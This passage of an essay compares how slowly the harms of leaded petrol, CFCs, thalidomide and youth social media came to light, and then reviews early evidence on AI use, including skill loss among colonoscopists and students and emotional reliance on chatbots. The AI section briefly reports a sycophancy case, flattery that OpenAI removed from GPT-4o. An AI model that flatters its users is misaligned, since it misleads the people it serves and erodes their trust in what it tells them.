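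UN scientists assess the ozone layer every four years. In 2022 they expected it to return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere, if countries kept to current policies. NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026) lists the next full assessment as due at the end of 2026. In November 2026 American government scientists still expected recovery later this century, and ABC Audio put the ozone hole's recovery in the 2070s.

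Even this successful treaty contained a mistake that took decades to show. Negotiators exempted ozone-depleting chemicals used as raw materials for other products because they thought that only 0.5 per cent would leak and that production would fall. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) describes research published in April 2026 which found that this use grew by 163 per cent between 2000 and 2024, and that about 3.6 per cent was leaking. Together, the higher use and leak rate imply emissions about 19 times what they would be with use at its 2000 level and a 0.5 per cent leak rate.

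The researchers estimate that these emissions could delay recovery at middle latitudes by 7 years, from about 2066 to about 2073. The UN's date for most of the world outside the poles is 2040, but the two estimates probably measure recovery differently, one by the chemicals in the stratosphere and the other by the ozone itself, so the gap between 2040 and 2073 is not the length of the delay.

### Years of ignorance and years of resistance

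The dates suggest how much of the damage each side in the dispute over gradual deployment can explain.

| | Leaded petrol | CFCs |
|---|---|---|
| First sale | 1923 | Early 1930s |
| First warning | 1922 | 1974 |
| Decisive measurement | 1979 (children's teeth) | 1985 (Antarctic ozone) |
| First US national limits | 1973 | 1978 (spray cans only) |
| End of use | 2021 (road vehicles) | 1996 in rich countries, 2010 in poorer ones, with exemptions |
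| Expected recovery | None for people harmed as children | About 2040 for most of the world, 2066 over Antarctica |

CFCs are the easier case because for more than 40 years nobody knew of any harm to hide. The treaty came 13 years after Molina and Rowland's warning, delayed partly by industry resistance and partly by reasonable doubt about an unconfirmed prediction. If every government had stopped CFC production in 1974, the atmosphere would still have contained four decades of emissions. But those last 13 years mattered a great deal because CFC use was much larger by the 1970s than in the 1930s.

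Whether warnings about leaded petrol were missing or ignored depends on what counts as knowing about the harm. If society knew only after Needleman's study in 1979, feedback latency was 56 years and the response lag, until the last country stopped using leaded petrol, was 42. If Patterson's paper was enough, the latency was 42 years and the lag was 56. If Henderson's warning was enough, people knew almost from the start and ignored the warning for nearly a century.

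None of these dates is quite right, because much of the ignorance was avoidable. If the government had begun the studies that its committee requested in 1926 and had followed children for 15 years, it could have had results in the early 1940s. Doctors had usable intelligence tests by then, and in 1943 Randolph Byers and Elizabeth Lord reported that 19 of 20 children who had apparently recovered from lead poisoning were doing badly at school. Those children had swallowed far more lead than anybody breathes in from traffic, and Patterson's clean methods of measurement didn't exist yet, so an early study might well have missed the smaller effect of traffic fumes. But nobody tried, so it seems fair to attribute at least two or three decades of the delay to a failure to look.

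Feedback latency and response lag are hard to separate sharply when the companies that sell a product also control the research into it, because resistance can look like ignorance. Anyone measuring latency from the published record will then overestimate how long the harm took to become visible.

The histories suggest that slower rollout would have helped, but for different reasons. Less CFC gas would have been in the air when the warning came. Some towns would have stayed free of leaded petrol for longer, which would have given researchers a comparison group, though this would have been useful only if someone independent had been doing the research.

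Both cases also give more reason for hope than the idea of irreversible adoption suggests. People kept their cars and refrigerators and had to give up only an additive and a gas, both of which engineers could replace. Petrol cars were deeply entrenched by the 1970s, but the lead in their fuel was not. For any technology that is spreading quickly, a useful question is whether the harmful part can be separated from the rest.

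### When the harm is easier to see

Leaded petrol and CFCs are famous because they went badly, so they may be a poor guide to how long societies usually take to correct mistakes. Thalidomide, a sedative that many women took for morning sickness, also went badly, but it was corrected much sooner. It went on sale in West Germany in October 1957. In November 1961 a paediatrician, Widukind Lenz, told the manufacturer that he suspected it of causing severe limb defects in babies, and the drug was off the West German market within two weeks. Other countries took longer, and Japanese pharmacies were still selling it in 1962.

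Four years was enough to catch thalidomide's harm because the defects appeared within months of exposure and resembled almost nothing else. Many doctors had never seen a baby with such defects, so a few cases raised suspicion. If the drug had instead lowered IQ by 4.5 points, Lenz would have had no unusual cases to notice. Roughly 10,000 children were harmed despite the quick correction.

American regulators did better by waiting. Frances Kelsey, who reviewed the thalidomide application at the Food and Drug Administration, kept asking for more evidence of safety, and the drug was not approved for sale there in those years. Doctors still gave it to nearly 20,000 people in loosely run trials, and 17 affected children were born in the United States. But Kelsey's delay was so valuable partly because the drug's use in other countries was revealing its effects. If every country had waited without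 running better tests, they would all have known less in 1961. This fits Gans's concern that each country would rather let another take the risk.

Road deaths are a better test of whether seeing a harm is enough to get it corrected, because nobody needed a long study to learn that cars kill people. Britain nevertheless abolished its speed limits for cars in 1931, according to a post on the academic blog Crooked Timber. In 1934, more than 7,000 people died on the roads. About 70 per cent of them were pedestrians and cyclists, at a time when barely one household in ten had a car, so the people harmed by fast driving were often not the people who gained from it.

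Parliament set a 30 mph speed limit in built-up areas in 1935, and deaths fell by more than 10 per cent in the first year. They were back up to nearly 8,000 in 1966, when far more people were driving. Deaths are now below 2,000 a year, and deaths per mile have fallen by around 99 per cent, according to Crooked Timber. Roundabouts, safer cars, better training and better medical care all contributed. The Australian state of Victoria made seat belts compulsory in 1970 and cut deaths by 13 per cent in a year.

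The history of car safety offers a lot of encouragement to people who favour learning from use. Each measure produced a result that officials could count within a year or two, so they could keep what worked and try something else. Cars became far safer even though they were entrenched throughout. But feedback was almost immediate from the beginning and the improvement still took most of a century, so faster warnings would not have sped it up.

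Changing Lanes describes a much faster case, in which the harm was visible. In 1913 a broken flask of mustard gas put a chemist in hospital for two months, and by 1917 armies were using the gas. In 1925, the year of the Surgeon General's conference on lead, governments agreed to prohibit chemical weapons. The lack of civilian customers for mustard gas must have made agreement easier, but several countries later broke it.

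### Warnings that turned out to be wrong

The history of a disaster can't show how reliable early warnings are, so the history of lead alone doesn't justify listening to them, which is more or less what Changing Lanes advises. In an invented example, 100 of 1,000 new technologies cause serious harm after a long delay. People warn about 90 of those 100, and also about 270 of the 900 harmless ones. Historians who study the disasters will find an early warning in nine cases out of ten, yet only 90 of the 360 warnings, or a quarter, were correct. The historians miss the other 270 because those warnings were about harmless technologies and have been forgotten.

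In a chapter on false alarms in the European Environment Agency's *Late Lessons from Early Warnings* (2013), Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner examined 88 cases that other writers had presented as regulation of something harmless. They judged only four to be false alarms. In most of the others, the risk was real, scientists were still arguing about it, or nobody had regulated anything.

One of the four was the American swine flu scare of 1976. The government vaccinated more than 40 million people against a pandemic that never arrived, and the vaccine caused a rare paralysing illness in a few hundred of them. Another was saccharin, which caused bladder cancer in rats through a mechanism that later turned out not to apply to people. For years, American products containing it had to carry a warning label.

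The finding is good evidence that opponents of regulation have exaggerated the number of false alarms, but it doesn't show that 84 warnings out of 88 are right. The cases came from lists of supposed overreactions, which would rarely include warnings that everyone ignored and that came to nothing. Hansen and Tickner also had to decide how to count disputes that were still open. The agency's reports were meant to draw lessons about precaution, and Needleman himself co-wrote the chapter on lead, so the reports are likely to be sympathetic to people who gave early warnings.

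A list of known disasters is also biased in the other direction, because it leaves out any slow harm that nobody has traced yet. In 1960 it would have left out both CFCs and leaded petrol. Someone drawing up the list today can't be sure where to put an open dispute such as the one over youth social media.

So we can't use these cases to estimate how likely the next warning is to be right. They are more useful for comparing the costs of different responses. A warning with a one-in-four chance of being right may not justify banning a popular product, but it would easily have justified the research that the committee on leaded petrol requested in 1926. The government could have paid for the studies while the fuel stayed on sale, and if Henderson had been wrong, the country would have lost only the money spent on them.

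## Youth social media and the difficulty of proving a harm while it spreads

More than twenty years after Facebook began, researchers still disagree about whether social media has harmed young people's mental health a lot, a little or hardly at all. The harms of leaded petrol and CFCs are now well established, so social media, if it is harmful, is a better guide to what a slow harm looks like before it has been proven.

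### An experiment that nobody planned

Facebook opened at Harvard in February 2004, admitted other American colleges group by group, and opened to the general public in September 2006. The company expanded gradually because it had too few servers to go faster, wanted to seem exclusive, and wanted new users to find people they already knew, not out of concern for students' health. As a result, students at some colleges had Facebook before students at others.

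Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022), in *Social Media and Mental Health*, turned this into a natural experiment. They combined the dates on which Facebook reached 775 colleges with more than 430,000 responses to a student health survey that ran from 2000 to 2008. Suppose 20 per cent of students at one college report depression before Facebook arrives and 26 per cent do afterwards. At another college, which is still waiting, the figure goes from 18 to 22 per cent over the same period. Whatever caused the four-point rise there was probably at work in both places, so the effect of Facebook is what remains:

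(26 − 20) − (22 − 18) = 2 percentage points.

This assumes that the two colleges would otherwise have changed in parallel. They may not have, since Facebook went to more selective colleges first, and students there already had worse mental health. Braghieri and colleagues therefore checked whether trends were diverging before Facebook arrived. They also compared students at the same college who had been exposed for different lengths of time.

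One study found that Facebook's arrival worsened an index of students' mental health by 0.085 standard deviations, about 22 per cent of the effect of losing a job. That is equivalent to raising the share of students with depression from 25 to 27 per cent. The effect grew with exposure over the two and a half years the data covered. It was larger for students who might compare themselves unfavourably with others, such as those who were poorer or lived off campus.

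The survey relied on students' self-reports and didn't record who used Facebook, although the first hundred colleges had 86 accounts for every 100 undergraduates by September 2005. The results also concern young adults rather than children. The economist Luis Armona used the same rollout to study careers rather than mental health, and found that students with longer access to Facebook went on to earn somewhat more.

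Still, this is probably the best evidence on what happens when social media reaches a whole community, and it appeared sixteen years after Facebook opened to the public. Most American colleges had Facebook by the end of 2005, so the comparison group lasted less than two years. The share of American adults on social media rose from 5 per cent in 2005 to 79 per cent in 2019, according to the American Economic Association's *Social media and depression*. By the time the study appeared, hardly anyone could have repeated it with a new group of unexposed students.

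Much of this delay was avoidable. The study's last survey responses date from spring 2008, and economists had been comparing changes between groups in this way for decades, so someone could have attempted most of the analysis by about 2009. For 675 of the colleges, the researchers had to recover Facebook's arrival dates from an internet archive's old copies of the site's front page. The company could have made the comparison during the rollout if it had been asking students how they felt.

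The rollout was gradual by any reasonable definition, and each step produced the evidence needed to judge the previous one, but nobody used that evidence at the time. A developer can do better by measuring slow-developing outcomes from the start, or by deliberately delaying access for some groups.

### Paying people to log off

Researchers can still study the effects of a product that nearly everybody uses by having some people stop using it. For *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Hunt Allcott and three colleagues paid Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for four weeks before the 2018 American elections. These users' well-being improved by about 0.09 standard deviations compared with people who stayed on Facebook. The main sample included only people who would accept $102 or less to leave for a month, so the experiment provides little evidence about those who valued Facebook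 most.

A larger pair of experiments, with 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users, took place before the 2020 election, according to *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election* (2024). Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) found in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* that deactivating Facebook for six weeks rather than one improved an index of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.060 standard deviations. For Instagram, the improvement was 0.041. In an exploratory analysis, people over 35 accounted for the Facebook effect and women under 25 for the Instagram effect.

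Effects this small are hard to detect. For an 80 per cent chance of finding an effect of d standard deviations at the usual level of statistical significance, an experiment needs about

n = 15.7 / d²

people in each of two equal groups. That is roughly 2,200 people per group for an effect of 0.085 and 9,300 for one of 0.041. With only 100 people per group, researchers can reliably detect effects of about 0.4 or more, so small experiments on social media were always likely to give contradictory results.

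Combining the experiments hasn't ended the argument. Christopher Ferguson, a psychologist at Stetson University and a prominent sceptic, pooled 27 of them in 2024 and found an average harm of 0.088 standard deviations. The margin of error included zero, and he concluded that the experiments didn't show a causal effect. A 2025 review by Kaitlyn Burnell and colleagues found that cutting back on social media slightly improved well-being in randomised trials. Ferguson's average is almost identical to the effect that Braghieri and colleagues found, so the two camps disagree more about how to interpret the effect than about its size.

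Neither kind of evidence shows how growing up with social media affects children, which is what worries parents most. The large experiments tested adults, and a six-week break can't show what growing up without Instagram would have been like.

### Haidt and his critics

The best-known case against social media is Jonathan Haidt's book *The Anxious Generation* (2024). Haidt, a social psychologist at New York University, begins by observing that American teenagers' mental health was fairly stable in the 2000s and then deteriorated, especially among girls. In a federal survey, the share of girls aged 12 to 17 who had major depression in the past year rose from about 12 per cent in 2010 to 23 per cent in 2019, before the pandemic. Haidt finds similar changes in several other rich countries at about the same time, which makes purely American explanations less likely.

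During those same years, teenagers got smartphones and moved much of their social life onto them. Haidt argues that this reduced their sleep, concentration and time with friends, and exposed girls in particular to constant comparison. He doesn't expect studies of individuals to reveal the full damage, because a girl who quits Instagram while her friends stay may become lonelier.

Candice Odgers, a psychologist at the University of California, Irvine, reviewed the book in *Nature* and argued that the evidence doesn't support its central claim. Researchers had spent years looking for large effects and had mostly found small, mixed associations. Where studies did find a link over time, she thought it was often because young people who were already struggling then spent more time online. She also worried that blaming social media would distract people from other causes of distress and from the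 shortage of treatment.

Much of the critics' case rests on studies like *The Association between Adolescent Well-Being and Digital Technology Use* (2019), by Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski. Survey researchers can usually analyse the same data in thousands of defensible ways, and may report only the most striking result. Orben and Przybylski ran all the plausible analyses they could identify on three surveys covering 355,358 adolescents in Britain and the United States. Adolescents who used digital technology more tended to have lower well-being, but technology use explained at most 0.4 per cent of the variation in well-being. Regularly eating potatoes was almost as negatively associated with well-being as technology use was.

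The comparison with potatoes is a useful warning about correlations in very large samples, but 0.4 per cent of the variation in well-being is more than it sounds. It corresponds to a correlation of about 0.06, so adolescents whose use is one standard deviation above average would on average have well-being about 0.06 standard deviations below it. This is similar in size to the experimental results, though not directly comparable, and an effect of 0.085 could mean two more depressed students in every hundred. Haidt and the psychologist Jean Twenge also objected that the analysis mixed social media with television and other screens. When they and their colleagues examined social media and girls separately, they found considerably stronger associations.

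*Social Media and Adolescent Health* (2023), a review by the US National Academies, which advise the government on science, concluded that the research didn't show social media changing adolescents' health across the population. The review didn't declare the products safe either, and it asked for design standards and better access to company data. According to Zon's *Divieto social agli under 16* (2026), a more recent report from the American Academy of Pediatrics warned that the available studies are not always of good quality and found that adolescents with existing mental health problems seem to suffer more.

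Haidt is right that his critics need to explain the timing. They can partly do so, since changes in how American hospitals screen for and record self-harm inflated some official figures, though those changes can't account for the rise in symptoms that teenagers report in surveys. But many other things changed in the early 2010s, and timing alone can't separate one cause from another. Braghieri and colleagues estimate, under what they call relatively strong assumptions, that Facebook explains about 24 per cent of the rise in severe depression among college students over two decades. If that is roughly right, Haidt has identified a real cause but overstated how much of the rise it explains.

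There is reasonably good evidence that social media does a small average harm to young adults. A much larger harm to young girls who use it heavily is plausible, but nobody has yet proved it or ruled it out.

### Why the answer has taken so long

People choose how much social media to use, and the reasons for their choice may also affect their health. Zon describes a study of more than 5,000 students in Lombardy, Italy. Compared with students who joined after 14, those who had a profile from the first year of middle school were later more than six months behind in Italian and almost a year behind in maths. But children who get a profile at 11 may also have less supervision at home or already be less interested in school, either of which could contribute to the gap.

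Following the same children over time helps show whether social media use or distress comes first. Jason Nagata and colleagues (2025) tracked nearly 12,000 American children from the age of nine or ten. When a child's use of social media rose above that child's own average, depressive symptoms tended to be higher a year later, while a rise in symptoms didn't predict more use. This counts against Odgers's suggestion that distress usually comes first, at least at that age. It doesn't rule out a third cause, such as a move to a new school that makes a child unhappy and also increases their social media use.

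Differences by age also make harm harder to prove. Orben and colleagues (2022) found in British data that heavier social media use predicted lower life satisfaction a year later for girls at about 11 to 13, for boys at about 14 to 15, and for both again at about 19. A study that averages over all teenagers would not distinguish these periods.

Individual differences can make a harm even harder to detect. Li and colleagues cite research in which momentary well-being rose with social media use for some adolescents, fell for others and barely changed for the rest. Suppose social media lowers well-being by half a standard deviation for one teenager in twenty and has no effect on the other nineteen. That would seriously harm millions of people, but the average effect would be only 0.025 standard deviations, and an experiment would need about 25,000 teenagers in each group to detect it reliably.

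The products also kept changing while researchers studied them. Facebook had no "like" button until 2009, and TikTok's stream of recommended videos has little in common with the college profile pages of 2004. Braghieri and colleagues caution that their estimates don't directly measure the effects of later features. A ten-year study of teenagers on Facebook that started in 2010 would have ended after many of them had left for Instagram and Snapchat.

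Social media companies hold the data that would answer many of these questions. *AI Chatbots Need the Guardrails Social Media Never Got* (Belli, 2026) describes how outside researchers lost access to it. Facebook suspended the accounts of New York University researchers in 2021, Twitter ended free data access for academics in 2023, and Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, shut down its monitoring tool CrowdTangle in 2024. Belli, who co-founded an ethics team at Twitter, adds that European law now gives researchers a right to data for studying systemic risks. The experiments around the 2020 election depended on a special collaboration with Meta, and the paper on users' emotional state appeared more than four years after the data were collected.

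Some of what companies knew came out through leaks. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, released internal documents. According to a 2019 slide among them, Instagram made body image problems worse for one in three teenage girls. The company replied that the figure applied only to girls who already had such problems. The research was small and proved much less than the headlines suggested, but outside researchers could have followed it up two years earlier if they had known about it.

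### Leaving alone and leaving together

A student may dislike what social media does to campus life and still be right to keep using it, because the parties, group chats and jokes are there. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2023), Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues measured this with more than 1,000 American college students. On average, the students wanted $59 to give up TikTok for four weeks while everyone else stayed, but would have paid $28 for everyone at their college to give it up, themselves included. For Instagram, they wanted $47 to give it up alone and would have paid $10 for everyone to do so.

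Once Bursztyn and colleagues counted the harm of being left out, they estimated that 64 per cent of TikTok users and 48 per cent of Instagram users would have been better off if the product didn't exist. Judged by the $59 alone, TikTok would appear to make its users much better off. The students were guessing how they would feel about a month without the app, and they might have missed it more than they expected. But the gap between the two prices is so large that at least some of it is probably real.

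As a social media product spreads, being without it gets more unpleasant, so usage can keep rising even if most users wish it had never caught on. Companies therefore can't rely on growth as a sign that their products are doing people good. The same pressure makes adoption hard to reverse, because no single student gains by leaving first. A rule that applies to everyone could solve this, which is a large part of the argument for age limits.

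### Australia's first year

Since 10 December 2025, Australian law has required ten large platforms, including Instagram, TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube, to take reasonable steps to keep people under 16 from having accounts. Companies that fail to do so face penalties, but children and their parents do not. In the first months, platforms removed, deactivated or restricted about 4.7 million accounts, according to Social Media Today.

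Australia's restriction had surprisingly little effect on children's use of social media. The country's regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, surveyed families just before the restriction and again three months later, and published the results in *Early days, early insights* (2026). The share of 10- to 15-year-olds with an account on a restricted platform fell from 52.4 to 42.1 per cent. But the share who used social media, with or without an account, fell only from 85.9 to 81.5 per cent, according to Anadolu's *Australia sees small drop in youth social media account ownership* (2026). About half of the children who kept an account said the platform hadn't yet asked them to confirm their age. A separate study in the *British Medical Journal* found no significant effect on use or time spent, according to Internazionale's *I divieti contro i social media funzionano?* (2026).

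Most children reported little or no change in their well-being after Australia restricted social media for under-16s, but this is not evidence that social media was harmless. If giving up social media improves a child's mental health by 0.085 standard deviations and only 4.4 per cent of children give it up, the average improves by less than 0.004. Detecting that would take more than a million children in each of two groups, and the regulator's main analysis covered 803, according to CADE's *eSafety finds early decline in under-16 social media account ownership*. The restriction also began everywhere in Australia on the same day, so no Australian children remained under the old rules for comparison. Introducing it state by state, as Facebook was first introduced college by college, would have provided more evidence about its effects.

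Encouragingly, the proportion of children who agreed that most kids their age use social media fell from 85.1 to 74.0 per cent, and fewer parents felt pressure to allow what other parents allowed. If families go along with social media because others do, their beliefs about what others are doing may have to change before their behaviour does. But among parents of children who used social media, the proportion who didn't know their child used it rose from 23.3 to 33.3 per cent. Some of the use may have moved out of parents' sight, which would make any remaining harm harder to notice.

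Three months is a very short time to judge such a policy, and the regulator planned its twelve-month survey for November and December 2026. The government intends to double the maximum penalty. The Straits Times' *Australia defends teen social media ban after study shows most still online* reports that a minister compared the restriction to the minimum drinking age, which people also break. Australia's highest court heard a challenge to the law in November. A month earlier, the lower house had passed a bill that would make platforms protect children from features such as infinite scroll and like counts, according to 정 and 신 in *12세 소녀 죽음 부른 SNS 막으면 끝?*, a South Korean television report.

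### Verdicts, settlements and people who have grown up

In the United States, correction has come mainly through the courts. On 24 March 2026 a jury in New Mexico found against Meta, and a day later a jury in Los Angeles found that Meta and YouTube had harmed a young woman through negligence, as Common Dreams' *'Earthquake for Big Tech'* (2026) reported. The New Mexico jury set a penalty of $375 million. A judge later ordered Meta to pay $567 million more and to limit users under 18 to 90 hours a month, according to Boston 25 News' *A look at major lawsuits against Meta and other social media companies*. The woman in Los Angeles, identified in court as KGM, won $6 million, and both companies appealed after a judge refused to overturn that verdict.

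In August Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion over ten years to settle with nearly every state, subject to court approval. The payments would average at most about 0.9 per cent of its 2025 revenue a year. Under the deal, teenagers will get default two-hour daily limits and won't see like counts, according to Arab News' *Meta reaches landmark $18 billion settlement with US states*. The changes apply only in the United States, and Meta admitted no wrongdoing, as Hindustan Times' *Meta's $18 billion settlement to close US lawsuit* noted. Thousands of individual cases remain. Two plaintiffs settled with Snap, the last defendant left in their case, just before their trial in November. *Snap settles with two teens during trial* (Novak Jones, 2026) reported that the next test trials should begin in March. Settlements get money to plaintiffs sooner but keep internal documents and executives' testimony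 out of public view.

The American settlement and the Australian bill are both meant to remove harmful features while leaving the product in place, much as refiners took the lead out of petrol. This could work well against compulsive use. It may do less about users comparing themselves with others, because Braghieri and colleagues found that Facebook caused harm before it had a like button.

Most of these measures come too late for the first generation of users. Someone who was 13 in 2012 turned 27 in 2026 and does not benefit from a restriction on under-16s. The states are to spend the money from Meta largely on programmes for today's children, so adults who believe they were harmed have to sue for themselves. Some of the damage may be reversible, since depression is treatable and adults in the deactivation experiments felt slightly better within weeks. But nobody can restore lost years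 of school or friendship, and some families are suing over children who died by suicide.

It is also very hard to tell which adults social media harmed. If Facebook raised depression among students from 25 to 27 per cent and prevented it in nobody, then 25 of every 27 depressed students would have been depressed anyway. The chance that Facebook caused any one student's depression would therefore be about 7 per cent. A civil claim generally has to be more likely true than not. KGM won by showing a jury what had happened to her, and by claiming that social media had worsened her problems rather than created them. Most people in her position have no such record of their childhood, and may never know whether they would have been happier without social media.

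## How soon the harms of AI use become visible

People who grow up with a chatbot may one day have evidence that most social media users lack, because the service can store every conversation. But a record of what a girl typed at 13 doesn't show how she would have turned out without the chatbot, and nobody has had time to find out. ChatGPT opened to the public in November 2022, so no study of it done by the end of 2026 can have found a harm that takes five years of use to develop.

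Some harms of AI, such as the flattery that OpenAI removed from GPT-4o, appear within days. In experiments, people have done worse on their own after a single session with an AI assistant, and some professionals have noticed their skills slipping after six to nine months. Studies of emotional reliance have lasted from a few weeks to a year, while payroll records cover more than three years of changes in hiring. The effects of growing up with AI could take a decade or more to measure.

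If a harm builds up steadily, a longer study helps far more than a larger one. Suppose regular use of AI lowers some ability by 0.1 standard deviations a year. After four weeks, the loss is less than 0.008 standard deviations. By the same formula as for the Facebook experiments, researchers would need about 265,000 people in each of two groups to detect it reliably. They would need about 1,570 per group after one year and 63 per group after five.

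### Doctors working without AI

Colonoscopy provides some of the best evidence on skill because hospitals already count what doctors find. A doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a randomised trial in which this help raised the share of patients with a detected adenoma from 40.4 to 54.8 per cent.

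A 2025 study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues examined how doctors who had got used to AI performed colonoscopies without it. The study covered 19 doctors and 1,443 colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres that introduced it around the end of 2021. The doctors found adenomas in 28.4 per cent of patients in the three months before the centres introduced AI, and in 22.4 per cent of the patients they examined without it in the three months afterwards.

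The researchers had expected at most a small effect. They told The Hospitalist that the fall appeared in several centres and among most of the doctors, all of whom had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and that it pointed to "a genuine change in behavior".

Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI in London, urged caution in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), because other factors might have contributed to the fall in detection rates. The doctors may have been more tired or rushed, since the centres' workload rose from 795 colonoscopies in the first three months to 1,382 in the next three, including those done with AI. The fall was also larger at centres that started with higher detection rates. The best doctors may have lost the most skill, but the same pattern would appear if some centres had an unusually good three months before they introduced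 AI.

Two other studies found no lasting loss. One of them, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), covers 5,013 colonoscopies done by 13 Norwegian doctors in three phases: before AI, with it, and after giving it up. Experienced doctors found polyps of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 per cent of patients before AI and 27.2 per cent after giving it up. Less experienced doctors' detection rate rose from 31.9 per cent to 39.5 per cent with AI. When the researchers allowed for differences between patients, they found that this gain largely disappeared after the doctors stopped using AI.

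In Japan, Okumura and colleagues put AI in half of a hospital's examination rooms from 2021 to 2023. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) compared 4,712 matched patients and found no decline in detection in the rooms without AI.

The Polish and Norwegian results may both be right. As Pedersen and colleagues point out, the Polish doctors were still using AI for some patients when they did worse without it, while the Norwegians had stopped using it. Doctors who expect a box to appear on the screen may search less carefully on days without one, and search carefully again once they stop expecting it.

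But the Norwegian study is less reassuring than it looks. Its margin of error for experienced doctors is wide enough to include a fall from 28.3 to about 23 per cent, nearly as large as the fall in the Polish study. In the Japanese study, three more years of practice could have hidden some loss of skill.

These findings offer some support for learning from use. The Polish effect, if real, appeared within three months and seems to be temporary, and patients may still benefit overall. Slow effects can also be good. According to HMP Global Learning Network, researchers at a 2026 conference reported that 0.11 per cent of patients examined in the AI era developed bowel cancer between 6 and 36 months later, compared with 0.21 per cent before AI, though other improvements in care may explain part of that difference.

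A critic would object that outsiders took more than three years to learn about an effect that was measurable in three months. The Polish data were complete by March 2022, but the study came out in August 2025. This delay occurred even though hospitals routinely record adenoma detection rates, a kind of measure that few other jobs have.

None of these studies could have found a loss that takes five years to develop. They also provide little evidence about doctors who learn with AI from the beginning. The Norwegian participants had all done at least 100 colonoscopies beforehand, and the Japanese study excluded examinations by novices. A doctor who has never worked without AI has no earlier skill to lose, so a before-and-after comparison would show no decline even if she ended up much less skilled than her predecessors.

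### A year in radiation oncology

Colonoscopy studies measure one number and can't show how a skill fades. In *From Future of Work to Future of Workers*, Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues (2026) followed 42 cancer specialists and administrators at a North American hospital system during its first year using an AI planning tool. The tool drafts the pattern of radiation to destroy a tumour while sparing the organs around it. The researchers held 24 interviews and five workshops, and observed 52 work sessions.

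At first the hospital saw only benefits, with planning 15 per cent faster and the plans slightly better. But one dosimetrist, a specialist who designs the treatment plans, had normally worked out three or four candidate plans by hand and now often stopped after one or two. Her plans were still acceptable, so the hospital's figures did not show the change. A senior oncologist said "My intuition is rusting", meaning that he less often sensed when a plan was wrong.

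At about six months, these vague worries became concrete. By month nine, at least three dosimetrists said they had become slower at planning by hand. When the researchers asked a couple of them to make a plan without AI, they could, but it took them longer than it used to. Some staff had already started to protect their skills. One person made at least one plan a week without the tool, and another ran a weekly contest to predict its output.

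This is good evidence about what the staff noticed and when, but weaker evidence about how much skill they lost. The exercise was informal, there was no hospital without AI to compare with, and the researchers changed the tool during the year by adding information about colleagues' decisions. People who have heard a lot about AI eroding skills may also be quick to blame it when they work slowly. The study could not measure a five-year effect, but it does give a rough idea of how long a slow harm can remain invisible to managers, one of whom asked what the problem was if everything looked good.

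### Learning with the answers available

Experiments on students can help separate cause from coincidence. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) recounts one in which Bastani and colleagues gave some of roughly 1,000 high school pupils unrestricted access to GPT-4 while they practised maths. These pupils scored 48 per cent higher in practice than pupils without access, but 17 per cent lower on a later exam taken without AI. A school that looked only at the practice scores would have judged the product a great success.

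People also seem to give up sooner after using AI. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports three experiments with 1,222 participants in which AI helped with maths and reading, but participants solved less and persisted less after it was taken away. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reports that the harm was concentrated among those who had asked for solutions rather than hints.

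People who ask for solutions may already be weaker or less motivated, in which case asking wouldn't be the cause of their later trouble. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and Fu, 2026) partly addressed this possibility by varying the cost of requesting help in an experiment with logic puzzles. Participants requested help more often when it cost less, and those who requested it did worse afterwards. Estimates of how well they would do alone were too high when based on how well they had done with AI.

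Some results are positive. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* also describes a study of 211 people by Contractor and Reyes in which access to an assistant raised scores on a later test, taken without it, by 0.27 standard deviations. Most of the gain remained a week later. The people who gained had mostly used the assistant to explain concepts, while those who had it write text for them lost their advantage when they no longer had access. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) reports an experiment in which less educated participants did modestly better on follow-up questions after using AI, and neither education group did worse. But the questions were about the task participants had just finished, so they couldn't show whether anyone had acquired a lasting skill.

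There is less evidence on independent judgment. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes a study in which people were more accurate while AI was helping them, but over the following weeks became less accurate on new items they judged straight after using it. Critics would predict this decline, but the study doesn't show whether it would have continued for years or stopped after a month, once people had noticed it.

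Defenders of gradual deployment can fairly say that these harms are quick to find and that better design can reduce them. In Bastani's study, a version of GPT-4 that guided pupils instead of giving them answers largely removed the harm. Critics can reply that pupils with homework due the next day may prefer the version that does it for them, and that a company that judges its product by how often people return may see no problem.

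It is much less clear how long the effects last. Barcaui (2025) gave 120 undergraduates a surprise test 45 days after they had studied, and those who had used a chatbot without restrictions scored eleven percentage points lower than those who had studied traditionally. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* covers a much longer period, using data from a commercial maths platform for eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release. It compares problems students can easily hand to AI with problems they can't, and supervised work with unsupervised work, and finds that students spent less time on the work and learned less from it.

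Nearly three years of data from real students might begin to show a harm that grew each year, but the data cover only one subject on one platform. To learn whether a pupil who relied on AI at 14 reasons worse at 20, researchers would have to follow the same people, test them without AI, and compare them with others who had used it much less.

### Emotional reliance

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned participants to use text or one of two voices, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or whatever they liked. By the end, participants were very slightly less lonely but spent slightly less time with other people.

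Everyone in the trial used a chatbot, so the season or the holidays could explain both changes. People who used the chatbot more were lonelier, saw less of other people and depended more on it, but lonely people may talk to a chatbot more in the first place. Random assignment doesn't rule this out, because participants decided for themselves how long to use it.

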